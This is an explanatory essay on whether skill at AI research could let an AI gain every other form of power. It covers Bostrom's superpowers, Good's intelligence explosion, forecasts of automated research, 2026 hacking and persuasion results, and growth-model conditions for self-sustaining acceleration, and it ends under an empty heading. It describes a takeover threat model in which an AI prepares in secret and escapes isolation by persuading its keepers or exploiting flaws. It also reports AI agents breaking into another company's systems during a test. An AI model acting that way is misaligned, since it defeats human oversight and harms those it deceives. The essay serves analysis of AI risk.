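# Intelligence amplification as a route to every other form of power

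## The argument and its terms

Intelligence amplification is skill at improving one's own cognition or building more capable successors. For an artificial intelligence (AI), this is mainly skill at AI research, which means finding better designs and training methods for AI systems and testing whether they work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argued that an AI with enough of this skill could develop every other intellectual ability it lacked and use those abilities to gain power over the world. On this view, an AI that was good enough at AI research could become dangerous, or make its owner dominant, even if it initially had no skill at persuasion, strategy or hacking.

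The term also has an older meaning. IEEE's reference article *Intelligence Amplification* traces the concept to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in 1956, and to Douglas Engelbart, who built an early hypertext system to help knowledge workers think. Ashby and Engelbart meant tools that extend a human mind, whereas Bostrom meant a system, usually a machine, that improves minds, including its own.

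### The six superpowers

In Chapter 6 of the book, Bostrom asks whether a superintelligent AI could take control of the world if one existed and had that goal. To answer, he lists six strategically important skills: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He calls a skill a superpower when a system excels at it sufficiently.

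"Sufficiently" here means that a system has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Outperforming the best human hacker would not give an AI the hacking superpower, because it would have to outmatch all the world's other hackers and security experts together, along with whatever AI systems they use.

It follows that no two agents can hold the same superpower at once. Suppose for simplicity that skill adds up across agents, and let *A* and *B* be the skill of two agents and *R* the skill of everybody else. If both agents had the superpower, then *A* > *B* + *R* and *B* > *A* + *R*. Adding these gives 0 > 2*R*, which is impossible because *R* cannot be negative. So an AI can be superhuman at AI research and still lack the amplification superpower. For example, if three companies each had an equally good automated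 researcher, none of the three researchers would have it.

The argument that intelligence amplification would yield the other five powers rests on Bostrom's view that human talents are the products of specialised machinery. People find seeing easy and textbook geometry hard, even though seeing takes a massive amount of computation, because the brain has dedicated circuits for vision. An AI could have equally specialised support for engineering or business strategy. A system good enough at designing cognitive machinery can therefore design whatever it is missing, including a capacity for empathy or political judgement. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the simplest case, in which an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills.

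Bostrom used the term "seed AI" for an early system that can improve its own intelligence. He thought such a system might resemble a clever but socially clumsy person, since amplification presumably draws on mathematics, programming and engineering. He warned against assuming that the mature system would have the same weaknesses.

In Bostrom's sketch of a takeover, programmers create a seed AI and at first do most of the work of improving it. At some point the AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers. Its capability then rises sharply, and it gains the intelligence amplification superpower, which it uses to gain the others. It then prepares in secret before acting openly. Bostrom also considered an AI on an isolated computer, which would have to persuade its keepers to release it or find a security flaw. If it could do neither, he suggested, it might first use its skill at intelligence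 amplification to become good at one or the other.

### Direct and indirect reach

That last example relies on chapter 3's distinction between a system's direct reach, which is what it can do now, and its indirect reach, which is what it can eventually do by first building the abilities it lacks.

Bostrom introduced the two terms to compare three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far better in kind, by a margin like the one that separates people from elephants or chimpanzees. Their direct reaches differ. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must happen in order, a collective does best on work that divides into parts, and some problems may require a mind of higher quality.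 But any of the three could develop the technology to create the other two, given time. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post from the reading group, therefore describes their indirect reach as the same in its summary of the chapter.

Indirect reach is a broad measure. Bostrom put present-day humanity in the same class as the three superintelligences, assuming that people will eventually create one of them. He even considered the possibility that humans of 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, were already capable of settling a large part of the accessible universe, if they had been a single coordinated group that was patient, alert to the risk of extinction and unopposed.

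The Stone Age case works only because the agent has unlimited time and no opposition. It can start with little and acquire the rest later, so its starting abilities hardly matter above some minimum. If it has rivals, it must acquire what it lacks before they respond, so its relative ability and speed matter a great deal. Bostrom gave this as the main reason to care how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. If it improves quickly, one project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all others.

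### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, published the core of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), about half a century before Bostrom's book. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He nevertheless wanted it built early, and opened the paper by declaring that human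 survival depends on this.

Bostrom credited Good with what may be the first statement of the idea, but the claim about superpowers starts from a less capable machine. Good began with a machine that is already better than people at everything, including machine design. A seed AI may be skilled at machine design and not much else, so the argument needs a step that Good's did not, in which the AI uses its design skill to develop other abilities.

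Both men describe recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help more. This can happen through a series of separate models, each doing part of the work of developing the next, as well as through a single program that rewrites its own code. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. Whether progress then speeds up or peters out depends on whether each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

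### What AI research works on

Most leading AI systems today are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers, example by example, to improve the network's outputs. This tuning, called training, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. "Compute" refers to this amount of calculation and, loosely, to the chips that perform it.

An AI company divides its compute among several uses. Training compute goes into producing a finished model. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas. Researchers train many smaller models, each with some change in design or data, and keep the changes that help. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff.

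Once AI systems do research themselves, inference compute limits how many of them can work at the same time. Suppose a company sets aside enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model. If a new version is just as capable but needs half as much computation per copy, the same chips could run 200,000 copies. The extra copies might still have to wait for experiments, because a chip that is running a copy can't also test that copy's idea.

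Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how much better the methods have become, leaving aside any growth in hardware. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If *C* is that amount of compute, then

*E* = 1 / *C*.

Suppose one year's methods take 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score on a test, and the next year's methods take 10²⁴. Algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. The developer can now match the old score with a tenth of the computation. Or, if the new methods help as much at the larger scale, it can use the full 10²⁵ operations to produce a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with the old methods.

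Skill at AI research directly affects *E*. A company can adopt a better training method as soon as someone has tested it, but a new chip factory takes years to build. So an AI that improved itself quickly would have to do so, at least at first, largely through better algorithms on existing hardware.

### Five premises

Bostrom did not set out the path from research skill to power as a numbered argument, and reconstructions of his book tend to begin further along. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a critical review, starts from the arrival of a superintelligence and goes on to the claim that some superintelligent agent is likely to acquire a decisive strategic advantage. An argument map from a university seminar, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, treats the AI's power to bring the world's resources under its control as a single thesis and lists it alongside separate theses about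 an AI's goals. The goals can be left aside when the question is what a system could do, or could enable its owner to do. The power thesis, though, contains several steps:

1. Research skill: an AI system becomes superhuman at AI research.
2. Feedback: the system's improvements raise its own research ability, or that of its successors, strongly enough to carry it far.
3. Conversion: the gains turn into other capabilities, such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.
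4. Control: whoever has the research skill controls the gains.
5. Timing: the whole process finishes before rivals catch up.

Any one of these premises could be false even if the others were true. The research-skill premise would fail if AI systems wrote excellent code but never became better than people at choosing which experiment to run. The feedback premise would fail if a superhuman researcher doubled algorithmic efficiency a few times and then found little left to improve.

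Conversion could fail if a system kept getting better at designing networks for mathematics and programming without getting any better at predicting people. It could also fail later, if greater ability did not lead to greater results. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might instead resemble the relation between an elephant and a mouse, in which the elephant has by far the larger brain but does not rule over the mouse.

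The control premise is ambiguous, because "whoever has the research skill" could mean the AI itself, the successor it designs, or the company that owns the chips. These three may have different aims. If an AI builds a more capable successor, all the gains might go to the successor.

A superhuman researcher is better than human researchers, whereas an AI with the amplification superpower is better than the rest of civilisation combined, including rival AI systems. So several competing AIs can become superhuman researchers in the same month, but one can gain the superpower only by getting well ahead of the others.

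### Sufficiency, priority and uniqueness

People who call intelligence amplification the key to every other power may mean that the skill is sufficient for power, that it arrives before other superhuman skills, or that it alone can produce them. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Similarly, a large fortune might be enough to win someone political influence, but it would not follow that influential people become rich first or that wealth is the only way to gain influence.

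The sufficiency claim is that if a system is superhuman at AI research, then it, or whoever controls it, can gain decisive power. This conditional depends on the premises about feedback, conversion, control and timing. It does not depend on the research-skill premise, that AI will surpass human researchers, so someone who doubts that premise can still accept the conditional. A forecast that such power will actually arise by this route requires all five premises. A weaker claim, about indirect reach alone, is that a system with the skill could eventually acquire the other abilities. This requires only feedback and conversion, because it doesn't involve rivals or a deadline.

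Priority is the claim that AI will surpass humans at AI research before it surpasses them at persuasion, hacking or the other strategic skills. It therefore depends on the research-skill premise and on a comparison that isn't in the list. Priority could be true even if feedback were weak and superhuman research led to nothing dramatic. It could also be false while sufficiency was true. In that case, an AI with superhuman hacking skill, or the people directing it, might seize power while the AI's research was still mediocre. Intelligence amplification would still be a possible route to power, but it would come too late to matter.

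Uniqueness is the claim that intelligence amplification can produce the other superpowers and that no other skill can. Feedback and conversion together imply the first part. None of the five premises supports the second, and Bostrom himself rejected it. He pointed out that a system with the strategizing superpower might manoeuvre to become the project that human programmers and computer scientists focus on, and so reach superintelligence through their research instead of its own.

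## Why AI research skill may become superhuman first

The argument that AI will surpass people at AI research before it does so at the other strategic skills is based partly on the nature of the work and partly on the position of the companies that build AI.

### Reasons to expect research first

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. A researcher reads papers, writes code, runs experiments on a cluster of chips and studies the results. An AI system can do all of this through text and code, whereas an AI chemist has to wait for a person or a robot to mix the chemicals.

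Much of AI research also produces results that a program can check. That suits reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. It works best when scores are quick and inexpensive to compute and hard to cheat. A program can check whether code passes its tests, or whether a small model trained with a new method makes fewer errors than one trained with the old method. Nobody has a comparable automatic score for diplomatic strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail.

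AI companies already have the material and experts needed to train an AI researcher. They hold the code for their own models and the records of past experiments, including unpublished failures. They also employ people who can tell whether a piece of AI research is sound. To train an AI diplomat, they would have to find both the records and the experts elsewhere.

AI companies would also gain directly from automating their own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A company with automated researchers could save part of that money and use their discoveries in its next model.

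Finally, each human researcher takes decades to educate, but once a company has trained one good AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after AI could do a researcher's whole job, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. So an AI workforce might outperform every human research team even if no single copy was better than the best human researcher.

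### An easy result to check and a hard one

Suppose a company asks an AI to make a training program run faster without changing what it computes. The AI rewrites part of the code, then a checking program runs the old and new versions on the same data, confirms that the outputs match and compares the times. If the new version takes 8 minutes instead of 10, the AI earns a score for a 20 per cent saving. No person has to judge the work, and the company can repeat the exercise with thousands of variations.

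Suppose a company asks an AI for a better architecture, meaning the arrangement of a neural network's parts and the connections between them. The AI proposes one, and a small test model built on it does well. But some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones, and others help only at large scale. To be certain, the company has to train a full-sized model, which can take months and a large share of its chips.

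Research tasks differ greatly in how quickly they give feedback. If a speed test takes ten minutes, one machine can run about 13,000 of them in the three months that a full-sized training run might take. Most research tasks fall between these extremes, because researchers test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate. But the extrapolation can be wrong. An AI that learned only from small tests could become very good at finding ideas that work only in small models.

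Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with architectures. They point out that this could produce a period of rapid growth that later stalls. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of computation. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Further work on that process can never bring the total below 50, because the second process still uses 50 units. Some easily checked tasks also leave little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

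An AI could be far better than any human at the part of AI research whose results can be checked and still be unable to replace a research team.

### Research taste

The missing part is what AI researchers call "research taste". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment, which matters a lot when chips are scarce.

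Research taste is hard to train by reinforcement learning because the results that matter most are rare. A company may complete only a few full-sized training runs a year, and each one combines many decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones led to a good result. Rewarding an AI for agreeing with the company's senior researchers would tend to teach it to match their judgement, including their mistakes, when the aim is to surpass it. Small experiments are a partial solution, because an AI could predict the outcomes of thousands of them and learn from its errors. It is unclear how much of this taste would carry over to the largest models.

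Standard tests of AI systems reveal little about the problem, because the people who write them prefer tasks with clear answers. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tries to correct for this. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks, grouped under deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI notes that adjusting a small, old language model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. It divides tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

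Epoch AI also acknowledged that its list describes how people do research today, and that future systems might make progress in completely different ways. An AI with mediocre taste might compensate by trying far more ideas than a human team could. But it would have to test those ideas without using many resources, and the architecture example shows why that is not always possible.

### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

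Because coding and taste may improve at different speeds, AI Futures Project separates them in its stages of AI progress:

| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | All of an AI company's coding work, in place of its whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the company's AI research, with taste that matches its best human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
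| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the top human experts |
| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at a level above the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The model measures these gaps in standard deviations, a unit of how far a person is from the average. If a company's best researcher is 3 standard deviations above its median researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be twice that far above the best, which puts it 9 above the median.

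The name of the second stage, "superhuman AI researcher", is a little misleading, because the AI only has to match the best person's research taste. It counts as superhuman because the company can have that level of taste in every research role at once, along with full automation of coding. The definition also limits the AI to 1 per cent of the company's compute for research decisions and 5 per cent for coding.

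In the first stage, experiments that took a programmer a week to set up might be ready in an hour. The company then has too few chips to run them all, and further improvements in coding help less and less. How soon the second stage follows depends on how good the AI's research taste already is when coding becomes automatic and how quickly it improves from there. Nobody has measured that rate directly, but AI Futures Project estimated it from how fast AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on other tasks. The less research taste resembles those tasks, the less reliable the estimate is.

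AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* made the same distinction earlier. Its "superhuman coder" implements experiments 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but doesn't have to think of them or decide which matter most. Two of the forecasters still expected the first such system to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company. If they are right, the time between the first two stages could be short.

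Other forecasters treat research as a single skill. For example, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, does not separate research taste from software engineering in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR says this limits the model, which can be used to estimate when AI research will be automated but not how fast AI would improve afterwards. In AI Futures Project's model, that speed depends on superhuman taste.

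The order of the stages is weak evidence that research comes first. A superhuman researcher appears before an AI that equals experts at everything, but the list has no separate stage for hacking or persuasion. An AI could therefore surpass human hackers long before it reached the second stage without contradicting the model. AI Futures Project also calls its translation from research skill into general ability very rough.

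### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that automation should spread widely through the economy before it takes over research completely. In their view, research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning, because researchers must also finish long projects, work with colleagues, operate unfamiliar software and interpret images as well as text. They think an AI that could do all this could already do most other jobs.

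Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 of the job's tasks from a US government database of occupations and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for 6 of them, including only one of the five most important. They then had a language model sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations and found a similar pattern, with much of the work needing physical presence or complex use of a computer.

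This is better evidence about research in general than about AI research. The most important task on the medical scientist's list is following safety procedures with toxic materials, which researchers who train neural networks don't handle. But long projects and coordination with colleagues are as much a part of AI research as of medical research. So the argument gives little reason to expect that automating AI research will have to wait for robots, but some reason to expect that it will have to wait for systems that can work independently for weeks, which would also be useful in many other office jobs.

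Erdil and Barnett also dispute that companies have a commercial incentive to automate research first. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries because others copy them. They therefore expect AI companies to earn more from automating ordinary work. This argument is weaker for AI research inside an AI company, which can use a new training method immediately and keep it secret for a while. A company could also sell office assistants to its customers while using its best systems to improve the next model, and the sales might even pay for the research.

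The disagreement is about which AI skills will come first and how much economic value they will produce, not about what AI can eventually do. In a reply beneath the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a co-author wrote that he expects AI to match or exceed people in virtually all domains in the long run.

### Hacking and persuasion in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model to receive that label. This was direct evidence about which skills become superhuman first, and at first sight it suggested that cybersecurity would come before AI research.

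According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser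 opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are remarkable, but OpenAI was judging its own model against its own threshold. The tests it described measured whether Astra could break particular pieces of software. They didn't compare Astra with the best human hackers or set it against a security team that was watching for an attack and could respond.

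*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, including experts. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, and 6,923 people took part as the targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

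Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap narrowed to 4.1 points, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be chance. The AI normally replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come largely from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

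In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence. But when the researchers surveyed participants from the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Almost five months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

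The participants were volunteers from an online survey panel talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to voters who close the chat window after ten seconds or to arguments between friends.

Meanwhile, people were still in charge of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published five days after the Astra announcement, reported that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's agents wrote. A person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also described its AI-led research as work under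 human supervision.

### Better than experts, but short of a superpower

Neither result shows a superpower in Bostrom's sense, which requires a system to outmatch everyone else combined. In hacking, everyone else includes defenders who use the same model. OpenAI planned to give defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities, and once they find and repair a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it.

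The AI beat the debaters at persuasion one at a time. To have a superpower in persuasion, an AI would have to prevail over all the political parties, newspapers, advertisers and friends trying to persuade the same people, including those with AI of their own.

The three skills were also tested very differently. The persuasion experiments used short conversations on set topics, whereas OpenAI's description of its research covers whole projects and choosing between them. On similarly short tasks, AI research looks much more advanced. Eth and Davidson reported in March 2025 that the best systems could already outperform human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, although people did better when they had more time. If a 14-minute conversation can count as superhuman persuasion, a two-hour programming task can count as superhuman research, and research was not clearly the last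 of the three to become superhuman. The 2026 evidence fits a simpler pattern in which AI surpasses experts at short, well-defined tasks in each field before it can run a long project in any of them.

Hacking skill should also become superhuman early, for many of the same reasons as AI research skill. Hacking takes place on computers, a company can run many copies of an AI hacker, and a program can check whether an attack worked. Only the in-house expertise and the direct commercial gain favour AI research in particular. Persuasion is harder to explain this way, since opinions are slow and expensive to measure. But the models in the experiments needed no special training in persuasion, because they could already write fluent, fact-filled text very quickly.

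### If research skill comes second or third

Superhuman AI research skill could be sufficient to gain every other form of power even if it didn't come first. A superhuman researcher that arrived after superhuman hackers and persuaders might still improve itself enough to dominate them. Its path might even be shorter, because a system that can already hack and persuade only has to improve those skills, not invent them. However, its rivals would probably have the same skills and would have had time to prepare.

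A skill that AI develops earlier, such as hacking, can also slow the research that follows. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. On 7 August, it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence of the model's hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the computing power for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved much of that power to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The restrictions therefore slowed work on the most capable model far more than they slowed research overall.

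Safeguards can still interrupt legitimate work after a model is released. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its protections might wrongly interrupt long-running tasks, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nonetheless describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, so its hacking ability had not prevented a broad release.

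If broad automation comes first, Bostrom's seed AI, which excels at design but is poor at everything else, would never exist, because the first superhuman AI researcher could already do legal and accounting work competently. It would also appear in a world where many companies depended on capable AI and where, as Erdil and Barnett expect, waves of job losses had already changed public opinion of AI. A single project would find it harder to prepare in secret the way the AI does in Bostrom's sketch.

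Even if research skill developed later than other skills, an AI that discovers better training methods can improve its successor's persuasion, hacking and research together. Winning arguments, by contrast, does not make an AI more persuasive. An AI skilled at research could therefore overtake systems that had a long lead in a single skill, provided that each round of improvement made the next one easier or faster.

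## The feedback loop and the condition for it to sustain itself

Whether each round of improvement makes the next one faster depends on two opposing effects. A more capable AI does more research, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Cunningham and colleagues take economists' standard model of how discoveries get harder and extend it in stages to include research done by AI.

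### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the pace of innovation depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. For AI, let *E* be algorithmic efficiency, *F* research effort and *I* the improvement in efficiency per year. A common form of the Jones equation is

*I* = *θ* × *F*^λ × *E*^φ,

where ^ marks a power and *θ* is a constant for the overall productivity of research.

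The exponent λ allows for losses when many researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of improvement. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the equation to AI and let λ be lower than 1, since researchers working in parallel may duplicate work or wait for each other's results.

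The exponent φ is the percentage change in new improvements caused by a 1 per cent change in existing efficiency, if research effort stays the same. This elasticity measures how past progress affects the search for more.

Suppose a fixed team starts with an efficiency of 1. If φ is 0, the team adds the same amount every year, so efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33. If φ is 1, the yearly improvement grows in proportion to efficiency, so efficiency might go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If φ is between 0 and 1, the yearly improvements get larger in absolute terms but smaller as percentages. A fixed team's growth rate rises only if φ is above 1.

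According to Cunningham and colleagues, economists have found φ to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth there has required ever more research. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms also suggest that φ is below 1. But the essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival explanation of the industrial evidence, in which entrepreneurs abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and switch to a new one that is easier to improve. Something similar could happen in AI if researchers replaced neural networks with another kind of system. Progress on each kind of system might then slow without slowing AI progress overall.

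### Letting AI do research

In the next stage, AI systems do some of the research. Their capability, *Q*, depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues hold training compute fixed to isolate the effect of better algorithms.

Algorithmic efficiency now affects new improvements in two ways. It still has the direct effect measured by φ, and it also makes AI systems more capable, so they contribute more to research. Cunningham and colleagues call this second route the core feedback loop.

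The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If φ is also 0.4, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 per cent in total.

This sum is the total elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency. AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if

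φ + (response of new improvements to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

If the total is below 1, as in the example, progress continues, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. With a total of 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If the total is above 1, the doublings get shorter. In the example, doubling the responsiveness of AI's contribution to research from 0.8 to 1.6 would be enough to achieve this. The loop would then have a strength of 0.8 and the total would be 1.2, even if discoveries were no easier to find.

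If the total elasticity stayed above 1 forever, doubling times would shrink so quickly that efficiency would reach infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. No real system can do this, so the elasticity must eventually fall. Self-sustaining acceleration can be temporary, because it requires only that growth is currently speeding up without any increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

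Efficiency could also accelerate without capability accelerating, for example if capability had a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues see little sign of one so far. Each tenfold increase in training compute has added a roughly constant amount to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, over many orders of magnitude.

### The return to research

Nobody has much experience of AI doing research, so the total elasticity is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues solve part of this problem by combining human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into the single quantity *F*. They assume that discoveries get harder at the same rate whichever input produces them, so they can use the record of human research to estimate how quickly AI researchers would run into diminishing returns.

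Let *s* be the response of research effort to capability and *q* the response of capability to efficiency. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by *s* × *q* per cent, which raises the rate of improvement by λ × *s* × *q* per cent. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

φ + λ*sq* > 1.

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive as long as φ is below 1, gives

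[λ / (1 − φ)] × *s* × *q* > 1.

In words, this is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research, *r*, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It equals λ / (1 − φ), which can be derived from the case where efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Dividing the Jones equation by *E* gives that growth rate as *θ* × *F*^λ × *E*^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, rising efficiency lowers the growth rate, so keeping it steady requires research effort to rise such that λ times the growth rate of *F* equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of *E*. Efficiency therefore grows λ / (1 − φ) times as fast as research effort. Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so *r* equals the same ratio.

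For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 10 months, *r* is 1.2. If parallel work causes no loss, φ is then only about 0.17. So *r* can be above 1 even when efficiency growth would slow steeply under a fixed human team. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports estimates of *r* for AI both above and below 1.

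Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the condition. If a different scale doubled every percentage gain in capability, *q* would double and *s* would halve, leaving their product unchanged.

An *r* above 1 is not enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. If *r* is 1.2 but a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds only 0.5 per cent to research effort, the product of the two is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration for 2026 also gave a product below 1.

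### When the condition reduces to *r* > 1

Eth and Davidson consider the case where AI does all AI research and the amount of hardware is fixed. They assume that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers once efficiency has doubled. The product *s* × *q* is then 1, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is *r* > 1.

One illustration of the threshold is an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two AIs need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need 4.5 months. The number of AIs doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

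Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes 3 papers, which two AIs write in 1.5 months, and the third takes 4.5 papers, which four AIs write in a little over a month. Discoveries are still getting harder, but the number of AIs is growing faster than the number of papers each doubling needs. If the pattern continued without limit, the model would produce infinitely many doublings within 8 months.

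The one-for-one assumption holds partly by definition. Eth and Davidson say AI software has doubled when a gain in capability helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. But *E* measures the computation needed to train a model, and a company can double training efficiency without being able to run twice as many copies.

The difference arises when a company finds a way to make its models smaller. Developers usually increase a model's size and the amount of training data together. A model half the size therefore trains on about half the data, so training it takes about a quarter of the compute, while running it takes half. If all progress came from smaller models and the company used it only to run more copies, a fourfold rise in training efficiency would double the number of AI researchers. The product *s* × *q* would be 0.5, so *r* would have to exceed 2.

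Eth and Davidson expect training efficiency and running efficiency to grow at similar rates, because other improvements reduce only the cost of running a model. They cite OpenAI's finding that the training efficiency of image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months and their running efficiency about every 15 months. A company can also use better training methods to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one, which could make *s* × *q* higher than an estimate based only on the number of copies. But research effort would grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers if the extra researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

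### Five doublings

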